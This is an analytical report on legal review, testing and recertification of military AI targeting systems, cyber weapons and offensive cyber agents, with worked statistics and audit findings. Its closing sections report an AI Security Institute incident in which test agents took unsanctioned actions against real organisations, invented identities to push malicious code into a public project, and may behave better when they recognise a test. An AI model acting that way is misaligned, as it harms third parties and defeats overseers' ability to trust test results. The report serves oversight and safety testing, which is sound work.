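A yearly review would catch gradual changes, or a run of small updates that nobody thought substantial, but it would be far too slow as the only check on software that changes every month. The main objection is that a legal office with dozens of systems would soon copy last year's opinion. Ministries could reduce that risk by limiting the yearly review to systems that select or propose targets, and by having the reviewer answer a few concrete questions: which version is in service, where troops have used it, what has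 gone wrong, and whether the original test data still resembles those places.

### Triggers and decisions

Between recertification dates, a unit needs to know which events should make it stop and ask whether the system needs recertifying. The original approval should list these events, because after an incident everyone involved has a reason to argue about them.

| Trigger | Example | Sensible first decision |
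|---|---|---|
| New model | Engineers retrain the recogniser | Retest it, and keep using the old version where that is still safe |
| New data or sensor | A thermal camera replaces a daylight camera | Suspend automatic attacks until testers have results |
| New target | A commander wants to attack lorries as well as tanks | Refuse that use until lawyers have reviewed it |
| New region or season | Troops move from desert into farmland | Restrict the system to its approved area and retest |
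| New enemy countermeasure | Tanks appear with tyres on them | Retest, and restrict use if civilian vehicles now look like targets |
| Incident or near miss | A munition dives at a tractor | Suspend use until someone knows whether it could happen again |
| New way of working | Analysts start to approve names in 20 seconds | Restrict the number of names each analyst handles |

The decision to continue using a system should be as formal as the other decisions, with a name, a date and a reason. Otherwise the system stays in use by default when nobody answers the message.

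A restriction is often the best choice, because it prevents the dangerous use and allows the others. It works only if the order reaches every unit that has the system and identifies the version it applies to. Whoever orders a retest must also decide what troops will do while they wait. Troops can go back to the old version if it is still reliable, but if the enemy has found a way to defeat it, they may have no good version to use.

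Suspension protects civilians from the faulty system but not necessarily from its replacement. A battery that loses its loitering munitions may fire unguided artillery at the same tanks and harm more civilians. The official who suspends a system should ask what the troops will use instead. When the alternative is worse, the official may have reason to let troops keep using a munition that attacks tractors, but only in empty desert.

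The approval can set a threshold, such as two misidentified civilian vehicles in a month, at which use of the system stops automatically. Under this rule, a good system will sometimes be stopped because of bad luck, but a junior officer won't have to persuade a commander to stop using it in the middle of a battle.

### Illustration: an update that doubles the false alarms

The recogniser that monitored the road near the front wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles. Suppose the enemy now puts tyres on its tanks, and engineers retrain the software to recognise them. The engineers want to know whether the new version wrongly flags more civilian vehicles, and in particular whether its false alarm rate has doubled to 4%.

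Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The test is two-sided, which means that it looks for a fall as well as a rise. They also want 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. Those two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the number of examples:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)²

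The result is about 1,140 civilian vehicles for each version. On average, the old version would wrongly flag 23 of them and the new one 46.

With only 200 civilian vehicles per version, a test has about a one in five chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, takes about 3,800 vehicles per version. Testers can sometimes use fewer images by running both versions on the same set. If the new version repeats every old mistake and adds some of its own, about 400 images are enough to detect the doubling. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, testers still need about 1,140.

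Finding no significant difference does not prove that the update is safe, because a test with 80% power to detect a doubling of the error rate will miss such a doubling one time in five. The reviewer should agree on the largest acceptable increase before testing, then ask the testers to rule out anything larger.

Suppose the testers find 46 false alarms, and 21 of them come from the 60 lorries in the sample carrying tyres. The new version wrongly flags 35% of those lorries but only 2.3% of the other civilian vehicles. The overall false-alarm rate therefore depends on how many civilian vehicles are lorries carrying tyres. It is 4% when they make up 5% of civilian vehicles, as in the sample, and about 2.6% when they make up 1%.

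If the new version has a false-alarm rate of 4% and finds 90% of the tanks, as the old one once did, the share of correct alerts falls from 70% to 54% on the road near the front and from 18% to 10% in the town. It would be sensible to release the new version only where the enemy is using tyres, require a second image before anyone acts on an alert for a lorry, and send the engineers more pictures of lorries carrying tyres. If the same software steered a munition, the US Army would find it hard to deny that the weapon's expected effects had changed substantially, and its lawyers would need to write a new opinion.

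### Monitoring without an answer key

The testers could count mistakes because they knew which vehicles were civilian. Units in combat rarely have that information. A munition destroys what it hits, often where nobody can inspect the wreck, and a unit may report a destroyed tank only because the software identified one. Almost nobody goes back to check the vehicles that the recogniser ignored, so a missed tank does not appear in the reports.

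The examples that people check are also a skewed sample. An analyst who examines every alert can calculate what share are correct. Calculating the false alarm rate also requires the number of civilian vehicles that passed without an alert, and nobody has checked those vehicles.

Monitoring can use several kinds of indirect evidence instead:

- Inputs. Software can compare new images with the test images for brightness, terrain, camera angle and the size of the vehicles. A large difference shows that the system is working in unfamiliar conditions, though not that it is making more mistakes.
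- Outputs. A sudden change in the number of alerts or in the confidence scores deserves an explanation.
- Disagreement. Operators abort attacks and reject suggestions, and a second sensor may contradict the first. A cluster of such cases in one district may point to a fault.
- Known vehicles. The army can drive its own lorries and a captured tank past a surveillance drone every week, and count the errors.
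- Sampled footage. Specialists can label a random selection of recorded vehicles, including those the software ignored.

Indirect evidence such as the number of alerts needs care, because the count alone cannot show whether the recogniser has got worse or the enemy has grown stronger. Near the front, the original recogniser produces about 64 alerts for every 1,000 vehicles. If its false alarm rate doubles, that rises to 83. But an unchanged recogniser would also produce 83 alerts if the number of military vehicles in that 1,000 rose from 50 to 72.

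Sampled footage is the most useful of these methods because it measures the errors directly. At 50 civilian vehicles a day, specialists would collect 1,140 examples in 23 days, which is slow for a battle but fast compared with a yearly review. The specialists need better information than the software had, such as a second camera or a later image, and should mark a vehicle as unknown when they are unsure. The method suits surveillance drones more than munitions, which may transmit only a few seconds of video before impact.

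Staff can use easily collected signals to decide where to sample more heavily, and use the labelled sample to help decide whether to continue or restrict the system's use. Staff who repeat an ordinary significance test at the 5% level every morning will eventually get a false warning, so they should use statistical methods designed for repeated checks.

### Drones modified at the front

Monitoring also requires staff to know which system they are monitoring. McKee and Colclough note in their Lieber Institute article that soldiers in Ukraine constantly alter their drones, and that a change on one side soon prompts a change on the other.

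Fitting a lighter frame to a remotely piloted drone raises no new legal question, but under US Army rules an incendiary warhead would call for a new legal opinion. Adding a cheap computer that finds targets by itself is a bigger change than either, because it turns the drone into an autonomous weapon. The US directive expressly covers older weapons modified to be autonomous, so the unit would need a legal review and, unless an exemption applied, approval from the three senior officials. If the computer only steers the drone towards a vehicle the pilot has chosen, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs just the legal review. The two computers may look identical and run much of the same code, so a lawyer at headquarters would struggle to tell from a photograph which one the unit had fitted.

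A unit can still try out the new computer on a range, but it cannot treat an attack on the enemy as an experiment.

Letting regional lawyers review modifications, as McKee and Colclough propose, would shorten the wait. They also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly, and to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review. The central office could do both by approving a range of updates in advance. It could let engineers retrain the munition on new images of armoured vehicles if the camera, warhead, target types and area stay the same and the new version passes a fixed test with no more than an agreed number of errors. A regional lawyer would then only have to check the test report and confirm that nothing else had changed. Any other update would go to the central office.

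One weakness of a fixed test is that engineers learn what is in it. It may also lack examples of the enemy's latest trick or of civilian vehicles that resemble it. The unit would have to add recent images from the front, chosen and labelled by someone other than the engineers. Labelling would probably take most of the time, since a computer can run 1,140 images through the recogniser in minutes.

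Local approvals should also expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless the central office confirms them. The central office would then see modifications from many units and might notice that two units had introduced the same fault. Expiry would also limit the damage if a brigade lawyer approved a modification under pressure from a commander.

### The 2024 monitoring duties and what replaced them

Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring only for weapon systems, so it probably does not cover software such as Maven. From October 2024, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) partly filled this gap. It left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive and concentrated on other "high-impact" uses of AI, including identifying people in real time for military action from biometric data alone, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist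 when that could affect the person's safety.

Agencies had to test and monitor such systems regularly, check whether their safeguards were still sufficient, and give the results to the operators. They also had to have people review changes in the context, risks and benefits "at appropriate intervals". Software that estimated civilian casualties before a strike needed rigorous testing throughout its life and oversight by trained staff.

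The framework did not specify how long an appropriate interval was, though it set yearly deadlines for other things. Agencies had to list their high-impact systems every year, and a waiver from a minimum safeguard lasted at most a year unless an official renewed it. The official also had to reassess the waiver after a significant change in how or where the agency used the system. A system with a waiver therefore had a firmer deadline for its next decision than one that met every requirement.

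President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded the Biden memorandum behind the framework, along with its "associated guidance". In its place, the White House ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and the government's budget office to issue a new AI governance policy within 90 days, by 3 September. It also asked for standard methods of testing national security AI, including methods for sustaining high-security systems, within 120 days. Agencies must then update their own guidance and review it every year.

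The new policy should follow the rules for other government AI where appropriate, and those rules require agencies to monitor high-impact systems. The old duties could therefore return in a similar form. But the memorandum does not specify how often agencies should check a system or who should see the results. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the US privacy group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for telling agencies little about how to protect people's rights in practice. The White House could fairly answer that a presidential memorandum sets direction and leaves details to later policy. In the meantime, an agency that had copied the old duties into its own rules or contracts would have a clearer basis for monitoring than one that had relied on the framework.

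### What government auditors found

The best public evidence on monitoring in practice is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 14 October 2026 audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for the approach, covering matters such as governance, testing and real-time monitoring. The memorandum is weaker than a formal department instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described it as something the Pentagon "has signaled that should be implemented", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

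CDAO, which succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022, oversees this work. It reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon transferred it to the under secretary for research and engineering. The people who check on Responsible AI therefore now report to the official whose job is to get new technology adopted.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The officials who answered gave a mixed picture:

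- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Three did not know.
- Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.
- Four said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities.

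These figures come from NPR, Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The three uncertain answers are the most relevant to recertification, because an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a system cannot rely on monitoring to reveal that its approval is out of date. The four who had identified no operational risks are hardly more reassuring, since an AI system without such risks would be very unusual.

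Some officials also described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps response said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much weapons work takes place. The Air Force said that the data, algorithms and characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent. A monitoring team can compare new images with a model's training data only if it knows what that data contained.

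The Pentagon has few staff who might help with recertification. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that only three of ten authorised Responsible AI posts were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's reorganisation.

The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Officials from four organisations told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it built its own oversight structure. The council still has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets,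 and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

By April 2026, the Pentagon had completed about 55% of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, leaving 29 unfinished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). Its targets were 76% by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal year 2026. Completing every task would still be weak evidence of safety, because the office had no measure of how well the armed forces were putting Responsible AI into practice.

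GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. The department agreed with both new recommendations by email, but GAO told NPR that the department had implemented neither by 22 October.

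The survey covered only ten projects, too few to show how common these problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was higher, so GAO cautioned against generalising from the sample. Some of the ten were at an early stage and might reasonably not have had a monitoring plan yet. Project officials answered between June and August 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting, and practice may have changed since. They were describing their own projects, so the seven positive answers are evidence of plans rather than of monitoring that auditors had seen. A project can also follow every Responsible AI tenet without having had a legal review.

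Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is an argument against long delays before fielding, but it gives little support for leaving these posts empty, because monitoring happens while troops are already using the system. The officials in the survey also said that better access to Responsible AI expertise would help them.

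## How offensive cyber tools are reviewed today

Military lawyers dealt with constantly changing software in cyber operations before they met it in AI weapons. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) explains that engineers generally tailor a cyber tool to one operation or target and may have to modify it often. Some tools wreck machinery and others only copy files, so lawyers first have to decide which ones are weapons.

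### When code counts as a weapon

Most definitions of a cyber weapon depend on the harm the tool causes. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert study, treats software as a weapon if it is designed, intended or used to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. *The Regulation of Cyber Weapons* (Tsagourias and Biggio, 2022) adds that the manual counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. A program that opens the gates of a dam is therefore a weapon, even though the flood causes the damage.

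Rule 110 of the manual requires every state to ensure that the cyber means of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. According to *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019), the manual's experts took this to mean that states must review cyber weapons before acquiring or using them. They disagreed about whether customary law also requires states to review cyber methods of warfare or to begin reviews during development. Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol to do both. The manual is not binding and represents only its authors' views, according to *Tallinn Manual*, a page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre behind the project.

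Lost data is harder to classify than broken machinery. The Shamoon virus deleted data from more than 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Under the manual's definition, a loss of function counts as damage only if the owner has to replace components or reinstall the system. Tsagourias and Biggio think Shamoon would fall outside this definition, which they consider too narrow. They would include any tool meant to incapacitate a system. But the manual's definition might still cover Shamoon if the company had to reinstall the software on thousands of machines.

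Biller and Schmitt argue that code is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare because it lacks a feature that accepted weapons share, though some cyber operations may be a method of warfare. Two years earlier, Schmitt had directed the work on the manual, whose experts all counted malware as a weapon. Under Biller and Schmitt's view, parties to the Protocol would still have to review new methods. US policy covers only weapons, so a US cyber tool would need a review only if a separate rule required one. The test based on harm protects civilians better, because cutting a hospital's power does the same harm whether lawyers call the cause a weapon or a method.

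Spying tools usually fall outside all these definitions because copying a file damages neither the file nor the computer. But network access gained for spying can later be used for an attack. Brown and Metcalf, in *Easier Said than Done* (2014), consider it impractical to treat every cyber technique as a weapon, and would look at a tool's primary purpose in context. Tsagourias and Biggio point out that malware may use the same technology to gain access, spread and do damage, so reviewers can hardly examine one function alone.

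### The Air Force's rule on cyber capabilities

The U.S. Air Force avoids some of this dispute by reviewing "cyber capabilities" as a separate category. Its Instruction 51-401 covers any device, program or script intended to deny, disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate an adversary's information, systems or networks, so a tool that only deletes data needs a review. The instruction calls these capabilities "neither weapons nor nonlethal weapons", but lawyers have to apply the same legal tests to them as to weapons.

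The Air Force exempts from legal review tools for training, tools for use inside the Pentagon's own networks, and tools "solely intended to provide access" to an adversary's systems. *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says* reports that the 2011 version exempted access tools only if they served to collect data. The 2018 text drops that limit, so a tool that opens a network for a later attack could go unreviewed if a separate program does the damage. Lawyers would review the second program but might never examine how it reaches its target, which can determine how many civilian systems it passes through.

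The rule is also looser about changes to cyber tools. Lawyers must review every modification of an ordinary weapon, but not a "minor modification" of a cyber capability. A minor modification is one that operators need to deploy, control or recover the tool and that does not alter its intended effects. The exemption saves lawyers from reviewing every small fix, but it might also apply to an update that lets a tool run on a much more common type of computer. The tool could then reach far more civilian machines, even though its intended effects would be the same. Britain's broader promise of review would cover such an update.

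Air Force headquarters can delegate cyber reviews to the lawyers of a major command, who must send headquarters a copy of each review. As with other weapons, the reviewers can leave the legality of a particular operation to be assessed by the unit that carries it out.

Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany reviews cyber tools while it plans the operation, together with the precautions that protect civilians. This suits a tool built for one target, because the reviewer knows which network it will enter and what else depends on that network. They think the model could also be useful for AI systems. But a lawyer who first sees a tool during planning has little time to ask for more tests. As a party to the Protocol, Germany also has to consider the law while it develops or buys the tool.

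### What the autonomy directive leaves out

The Department of Defense excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, so the directive does not govern cyber tools that choose their own targets. The exclusion applies to the whole directive, including its requirements for human judgment and realistic testing, even when a tool causes physical damage. Three senior officials would have to approve a drone that finds and destroys generators by itself, but not a program that does the same thing through a network. The public does not know whether the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026 keeps the exclusion.

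Separate rules govern the approval of operations. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, from August 2018, established a review and approval process for the Pentagon's offensive cyber operations. It focused on delegating authority to the defence secretary so that US Cyber Command could act quickly, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. Officials who approve an operation know its target, which the lawyers who cleared the tool may not have known, but these officials may not be well placed to find a fault in the tool.

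In August 2026 Trump opened some government cyber operations to private companies. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), companies may propose operations against international criminal groups and help conduct them under government control. Officials must write "rigorous procedures" for reviewing these operations, and Wiley notes that companies need express written approval first. Vestner and Borgesano write that weapons reviews do not cover cyber tools intended for use below the threshold of armed conflict. The new procedures might therefore provide the only legal review of a company's tool.

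### What Congress learns

Congress added its own check in December 2017, after lawmakers had evidently felt left in the dark about military cyber operations, as Federal News Network reported. Section 396 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in two situations:

- Every quarter, the secretary must report the combined results of the military departments' legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons.
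- When the armed forces use an approved cyber capability as a weapon, the secretary must report it within 48 hours.

The duties were the same in an April 2026 release of the code, according to PolicyRisk's *Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons*.

Combined results need not include the lawyers' reasoning, and the statute exempts covert action. It also refers only to reviews by a "military department", meaning the Department of the Army, Navy or Air Force. Read literally, it would not cover a review by lawyers at Cyber Command, which belongs to none of them. The Air Force's view that cyber capabilities are not weapons also gives the Pentagon an argument for reporting less, though that view should not determine what the statute covers, because coverage depends on how the armed forces intend to use the tool.

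Section 395 partly closes these gaps because its notice requirement depends on the risk of the operation. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*, the committees must be notified of a sensitive operation within 48 hours. The criteria for a sensitive operation include a medium or high risk of collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The U.S. Code also requires a quarterly briefing that includes clandestine cyber operations. All these notices can come after the operation, so they help the committees question a decision but not prevent it.

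### How a reviewer judges a conventional tool

CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons* works through an invented case. A state develops malware that spreads through networks until it finds a particular industrial controller, which several states use to maintain military equipment. There it makes the maintenance machines damage the equipment. In tests, it also briefly slows every other computer it enters. A reviewer would consider four points:

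- **Expected effects.** The malware destroys equipment, so it is a weapon. It is not expected to injure anyone, which means that the rule on unnecessary suffering does not arise. No treaty bans cyber weapons as such.
- **Spread to civilian systems.** The malware passes through civilian computers on its way. It would be indiscriminate by nature if this inevitably caused them harm serious enough to count as an attack. Mere inconvenience is not enough.
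- **Reversibility.** A short slowdown ends by itself. If owners had to reinstall their systems, the harm would count as damage under the Tallinn Manual.
- **Tailoring to one target.** The malware does its damage only where it finds the controller, so the reviewer has to ask how likely a civilian factory is to use the same one.

The last point can matter even when the chance of damage to any one network is tiny. If the malware reaches 20,000 civilian networks, and one in 10,000 contains the controller, it will damage equipment in two of them on average. If the networks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 86%. A loitering munition can encounter only the vehicles in its search area, but self-spreading malware has no such limit unless its designers build one in.

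On the facts given, CCDCOE's analysis suggests that the malware is not indiscriminate by nature. An effective "kill switch", which lets the attacker stop the malware from spreading further, would strengthen that conclusion. The reviewer should ask whether the stop signal would reach the malware, since malware on a network cut off from the internet may be as hard to reach as a jammed drone. A built-in expiry date avoids that problem. The reviewer should also ask which computers the testers slowed down, because a delay that is only a nuisance in an office could endanger a patient in a hospital.

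### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet and NotPetya show how widely the answers can differ. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. NotPetya struck Ukraine in June 2017 and spread to companies in many other countries, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military for the NotPetya attack.

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya |
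|---|---|---|
| Effects | Destroyed machines at one plant | Disabled computers in many organisations |
| Spread to civilian systems | Wide, but with little effect on other computers | Wide, and destructive where it spread |
| Reversibility | The plant had to replace machines, while other computers kept working | Owners had to rebuild systems or restore them from backups |
| Tailoring | Did damage only where it found specific industrial software | Did not limit its damage to a military target |

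Tsagourias and Biggio call Stuxnet a good example of a discriminating cyber weapon and say it destroyed some 2,000 machines. The Tallinn Manual's experts thought that malware of this kind would not be indiscriminate by nature, even if it spread widely through civilian systems. A weapons review does not settle whether a state may use force against another, so these views do not make the attack on Natanz lawful. Stuxnet also left copies of itself on other people's computers. Tsagourias and Biggio recommend that malware destroy or deactivate itself, partly so that nobody else can adapt it.

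NotPetya would probably have failed a careful review. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as quoted by Biller and Schmitt, gives a very similar example of a destructive virus that is unlawful because it spreads uncontrollably through civilian internet systems. A reviewer would have had to consider where NotPetya could spread, even if its makers did not expect it to reach so many countries. Harm to civilians was easy to foresee because the malware had no way to confine the damage.

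### When a changing tool needs another review

Vestner and Borgesano propose that states apply the Tallinn Manual's standard to AI systems that keep changing. "Significant changes" would require a new legal review, while minor ones that do not affect the system's operational effects would not. They expect that lawyers may have to review some systems repeatedly, even during hostilities, and admit that significant and minor changes are hard to tell apart. Tsagourias and Biggio make a similar distinction for cyber weapons, and would have the commander check smaller changes before use.

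Vestner and Borgesano ask for more care with systems that learn, because the results of learning may be unpredictable. If a system makes its own targeting assessments, they also want the review to cover distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Their standard works better for updates than for learning, because an engineer who rewrites a tool knows there is a change to report. The Air Force's exemption is a poor model for systems that learn in service, because their actual effects change while their intended effects stay the same. The Tallinn wording is better here, but it requires someone to measure the effects. Armed forces can do this on a "cyber range", a practice network for training and tests, though Vestner and Borgesano warn that a realistic simulation is particularly hard to build.

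As with other AI weapons, the original approval of a cyber tool can list the changes that require a new review. One such change might be that the tool starts to act on a type of computer it ignored in the tests.

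## Applying review and recertification to offensive cyber agents

An offensive cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of an operation against another party's computers with little human input. A conventional cyber tool follows steps that its engineers wrote, but an agent is given a goal, such as disabling one program on an enemy network, and chooses each step based on what it finds there and the results of earlier steps. It may also write new tools during the operation.

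### What agents can do and what the US Army has disclosed

Some of the best official evidence comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that went wrong. In July 2026 AISI gave agents built on seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, with access to the open internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. The agents used deception to complete the task, although nobody had told them to.

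Attackers already use such systems. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army's research institute at West Point, dates the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025, when someone used Anthropic's Claude to break into several networks at once. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that by July 2026 researchers had found AI identifying security flaws, generating commands and carrying out parts of intrusions.

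Much less is public about military use. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes contractor documents for ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme at US Army Cyber Command. The documents describe the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions and call for agents that can find and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or completely. US Cyber Command, which serves all the armed forces, requested $138 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million a year earlier, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

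The Army's account is more cautious. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October that humans supervise all its agents' work. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The agents train in an isolated test environment before they work on the Army's network, and Eubank said none "have strayed to this point", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A good record on a friendly network is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave on an enemy network. None of these disclosures describes an agent that has attacked an enemy network on its own.

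### What exactly is the reviewer approving?

Suppose an army wants an agent to disable the software that schedules ammunition deliveries at an enemy depot. The agent has four main parts, and people can change each of them separately:

- The model chooses the steps. Its supplier may replace it with a newer version.
- The instructions set the goal and the limits. Staff can rewrite them in a minute.
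- The tools are the programs the agent can run. Engineers may add one after a failed operation.
- The permissions determine which systems the agent may enter and what it may do there, such as reading files but not deleting them.

If each of the agent's four parts has three versions, there are 81 possible agents. The reviewer should therefore approve one combination under one release number, and staff should not swap parts between releases. A digital fingerprint of the kind that protects a munition's software can confirm that all four parts match the approved release. But if the agent keeps notes from earlier operations, two copies with the same fingerprint could behave differently. The army can wipe the notes before each operation or include them in the release.

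Tools that the agent writes for itself are harder to handle. According to Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, one of the most pressing questions for reviewers is how to tell when a cyber capability is "new". If every program the agent wrote counted as new, a lawyer would have to read code throughout the operation, but if none did, the agent could build something the lawyer would have rejected.

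A workable compromise is to approve types of effect in advance. The depot agent might be allowed to write a program that reads an unfamiliar file format, but not one that copies itself or erases data. Separate software can block obvious violations before a program runs, but it cannot predict everything unfamiliar code will do, so a person should approve any new program that changes the target's systems.

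### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what needs review | Carries over | Reviewers can look at what the agent is able to do |
| Test evidence | Needs adapting | A practice network may lack the civilian systems the agent must leave alone |
| Approved conditions | Need adapting | Military and civilian users may share the same computers |
| Abort command | Fails when contact is lost | The agent can keep working without its operator |
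| Logging | Needs adapting | The enemy may find the log |
| US senior approval | Fails under the 2023 directive | The directive excludes cyber tools |
| Recertification | Needs adapting | More parts change, and a more capable model may find new ways past old limits |

The functional approach to deciding what needs review also applies to offensive cyber agents, because it does not depend on whether an agent is called a weapon. The depot agent can disable a military system, so it needs a review.

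The US Air Force's exemption from legal review for tools that only provide access does not suit agents. Whether an agent stops after gaining access depends on its permissions, and possibly on its own choices. The exemption would be reasonable only if something outside the model prevented the agent from doing more than gain access.

The list of functions should also include what the agent could build. Vestner and Borgesano's Lieber Institute article notes that a cyber device could count as a booby trap, which has its own legal restrictions, if it causes harm after someone performs an innocuous act. An agent could build such a device without any engineer planning it, so the approval should expressly forbid the agent from doing so.

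### Testing on a network that is not the real one

Testing agents on a cyber range has an advantage over testing munitions because it destroys nothing valuable and many copies of an agent can run at once. But Dotterrer and colleagues cite studies in which agents succeeded on imitation networks and then found nothing on live company networks. Newer models are more capable than the agents in those studies, but a range can still differ from the target in important ways.

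For a legal review, the most important difference between a test range and a real network is often that the range leaves out civilian computers. An agent cannot hit a civilian computer on a range that has none, so a perfect score there is no evidence of restraint. Testers should add simulated clinics, shops and water companies, some with confusing names or outdated labels, and count every time the agent alters one.

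AISI's test shows the danger of connecting the range to the real internet, even though doing so would add realism. The unsanctioned behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, and AISI discovered it only on the last day, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI has since decided that its testers must justify internet access each time, and it is introducing tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. A military range should go further and imitate the outside world on a sealed network. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House asks officials to plan an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money.

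Testers should also include tasks that the agent cannot complete lawfully. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt made it appear that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits, although some agents did so even when they had everything they needed. If the only route to the depot's software runs through a hospital's computers, the agent should stop and report failure, which an ordinary performance test would count against it.

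AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An agent may act recklessly on a real network if it mistakes it for a game, and may behave better in a test it recognises than it would in an operation. Good test results therefore justify more trust when software outside the model also enforces the limits.

### Illustration: 200 actions and one boundary

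Suppose the depot agent takes 200 actions in an operation, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving the authorised scope, for instance by changing a file on a computer that nobody approved as a target. If the actions are independent, the chance that all 200 stay within scope is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so the operation has about an 18% chance of leaving its scope at least once.

Reducing the chance per action to 0.01% cuts the risk for the operation to about 2%. But if the agent takes ten times as many actions, 2,000 in total, the risk rises back to about 18%.

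Independence is a poor assumption for an agent's actions, because each step depends on the ones before it. The unsanctioned actions in AISI's results were clustered. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19, in nine of its 43 runs. If those 17 had been spread randomly across the 43 runs, about 14 runs would have contained at least one. Later agents also found public messages and instructions that one agent had left, and reused its accounts. An unsanctioned action in one run could therefore make another more likely in a later run.

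If each action had a 0.1% chance of being out of scope, the depot agent would average 0.2 out-of-scope actions per operation. If those actions came in groups of five, only 4% of operations would include any, but each of those would include five. The 18% figure would then overstate how often operations go wrong without showing how serious the failures are.

An average can also combine easy and difficult networks. Suppose the chance per action is 0.01% in nine operations out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, where the agent struggles to find a permitted route. The average is still 0.1%, but the risk is about 2% for an easy operation and about 84% for a difficult one. An enemy who understood the agent might deliberately make a network difficult.

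Reviewers should therefore count complete operations instead of single actions, and report results for difficult networks separately. By the method used earlier for munitions, if agents stayed within scope in all of 149 independent runs, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of operations leave their scope. That many runs is realistic, since AISI carried out 122 in one evaluation. Testers would have to reset the range before each run so that no agent could find what an earlier one had left behind. The result would still apply only to networks like those on the range.

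### Conditions when civilians share the target's computers

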